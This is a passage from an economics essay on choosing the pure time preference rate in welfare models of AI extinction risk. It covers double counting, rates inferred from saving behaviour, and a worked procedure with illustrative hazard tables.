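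This result depends on how well safety spending works, and it assumes β = 2. With the higher estimate of β = 87, the sacrifice is about 14% of consumption, which is still a lot but not obviously unreasonable for protecting the entire future. The true sacrifice could be anywhere between 14% and the β = 2 result.

Koopmans's argument gives almost no support for impatience above the background hazard. The argument from partiality supports some impatience, but at a rate that should fall over time. The argument from sacrifice shows that the undiscounted model has to change, but the change could be to γ or to the assumption that we must always bring about the best outcome. None of the three arguments establishes a particular rate. The UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance* cites work that puts the plausible range for pure time preference between 0% and 1%, and uses the midpoint.

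### Rates taken from behaviour

Many modellers avoid the ethical argument by estimating ρ from how people save and invest. This is the best defence of existing AI models against the charge of double counting. If a ρ of 1% to 3% comes from that behaviour, extinction risk was never the reason for it, so a modeller can add AI risk without subtracting anything from ρ.

To get such a rate, economists can use the Ramsey formula in reverse:

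ρ = r − γg

If investments return 5% a year and consumption per person grows by 2%, ρ is 3% with γ = 1, 2% with γ = 1.5 and 1% with γ = 2. A reasonable disagreement about γ therefore changes ρ by two percentage points, twenty times as much as removing an AI hazard of 0.1%.

The defence is mostly right, but savers may themselves be discounting for extinction risk. Someone who expects a 0.1% chance each year that everyone will die should demand a return about 0.1 percentage points higher to give up consumption today. An economist who observed that return and applied the formula would unknowingly include the extra 0.1 points in ρ. Growiec and Prettner's footnote about fear of extinction allows for this.

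Probably little of this fear concerned AI, because long-run estimates of saving behaviour rely largely on decades when few savers had thought about it. Savers are more likely to have feared nuclear war. That fear would not cause double counting in a model that adds only AI risk, but it would in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, whose hazard includes nuclear weapons.

Savers also discount the future because they will die someday, and this effect is much larger. A death rate of 1% a year is ten times Stern's extinction hazard. A modeller who takes ρ from individuals' saving and then adds a death rate may count ordinary mortality twice, which could easily matter more than double counting AI risk.

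Nobody knows how to divide an observed discount rate cleanly into impatience and extinction risk. Beckerman and Hepburn separate the two in principle, but they call any estimate of the extinction part "extraordinarily speculative". The British government's separate figure for catastrophic risk does not help, because it covers much more than extinction. The division hardly matters at these rates, however, since subtracting 0.1 percentage points from a ρ of 2% barely changes the cutoff in Jones's model.

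A more serious weakness is that a behavioural rate may be wrong for a planner who represents all generations. Someone who wants a holiday this year rather than next has not expressed a view about whether people in 2500 matter less, and those people have no vote and no money in today's markets. Defenders of a behavioural rate say that a democratic government should respect its citizens' preferences, and that citizens do discount the future. Beckerman and Hepburn see limits to the moral authority of market rates, but they also warn against letting "elites or philosopher kings" choose the rate.

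### Mixing the two justifications

A modeller can defend a high ρ as a description of behaviour or a low one as an allowance for extinction. It is riskier to choose ρ to match behaviour and then justify it on ethical grounds as an allowance for extinction. A ρ of 1% may look more respectable when described as extinction risk, but the modeller probably does not believe that extinction is that likely.

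The mistake gets worse if a modeller acts on it by trying to remove AI risk from ρ. Suppose a ρ of 1% measures only impatience, but the modeller believes it measures extinction risk. AI makes up 58% of the total hazard in Ord's estimates, so the modeller lowers ρ to 0.42%. With γ = 2 and unlimited consumption, this lowers the cutoff in Jones's formula from 4.8% to 2.5%. The planner then rejects risks that the original preferences would have justified, even though there was no double count to correct.

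The opposite mixture, adding Stern's 0.1% to a behavioural rate of 2%, can also cause an error. A modeller might do this on the assumption that the behavioural rate covers only impatience, but if savers already allow for extinction, the sum counts some of that risk twice. The error is probably small, but the modeller should at least say which risks the extra 0.1% represents.

### A procedure for choosing ρ

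Mintz-Woo's estimate for climate policy adds up yearly rates for separate outcomes. This is a good method for AI modellers to use for extinction risks, but they need two sets of rates, one for a future with AI and one for a future without it, because the risks may differ.

The part of a risk that is constant over time and the same in both futures can go into ρ, and the rest goes into the model as an explicit hazard. A danger that will pass after a few decades should be explicit even if no policy affects it, because a constant ρ would continue it forever. The list of risks should also include unforeseen human-made dangers, since no survival record covers them.

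The table applies this to four risks, using figures that are only illustrative. It leaves out unforeseen dangers to keep the example short. As in the earlier examples, AI makes engineered pandemics more likely but halves the risk of nuclear war.

| Risk | Yearly hazard without AI | Yearly hazard with AI | Part in ρ | Explicit part without AI | Explicit part with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0 | 0 |
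| Nuclear war | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0 |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.02% | 0.034% | 0.02% | 0 | 0.014% |
| Loss of control over AI | 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Total | 0.0401% | 0.1441% | 0.0301% | 0.01% | 0.114% |

For each future, the part of the extinction hazard included in ρ and the part modelled explicitly have to add up to the total hazard. The modeller has counted some of the hazard twice if the sum is too high, or left some out if it is too low.

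The modeller then adds impatience, i, to ρ and repeats the calculation for several values of i, including zero. Publishing i and the list of hazards separately would let other researchers reuse the numbers without guessing what they include. If total wellbeing is infinite for some values of i, the modeller should report that too.

Suppose that wellbeing is constant in both futures and that AI raises it immediately. The table shows how much better AI would have to make each year of life to justify the extra danger. The last column shows the result if the modeller mistakenly includes the 0.1% risk of losing control over AI in ρ as well.

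| Impatience, i | Improvement needed, AI risk counted once | Improvement needed, AI risk also in ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 259% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 19% | 16% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 2% | 5.1% | 4.9% |

With γ = 2 and a year of life worth six years of consumption, even unlimited wealth can improve a year of life by only about 17%. An AI that brought unlimited wealth would therefore fail the test at i = 0 and pass it at i = 1% or 2%, whether or not extinction risk is counted twice. At i = 0.5%, the rate that the British government uses for impatience, the planner should reject the AI but would accept it because of the double count. A modeller who calculated only the results for 1% would miss this error.
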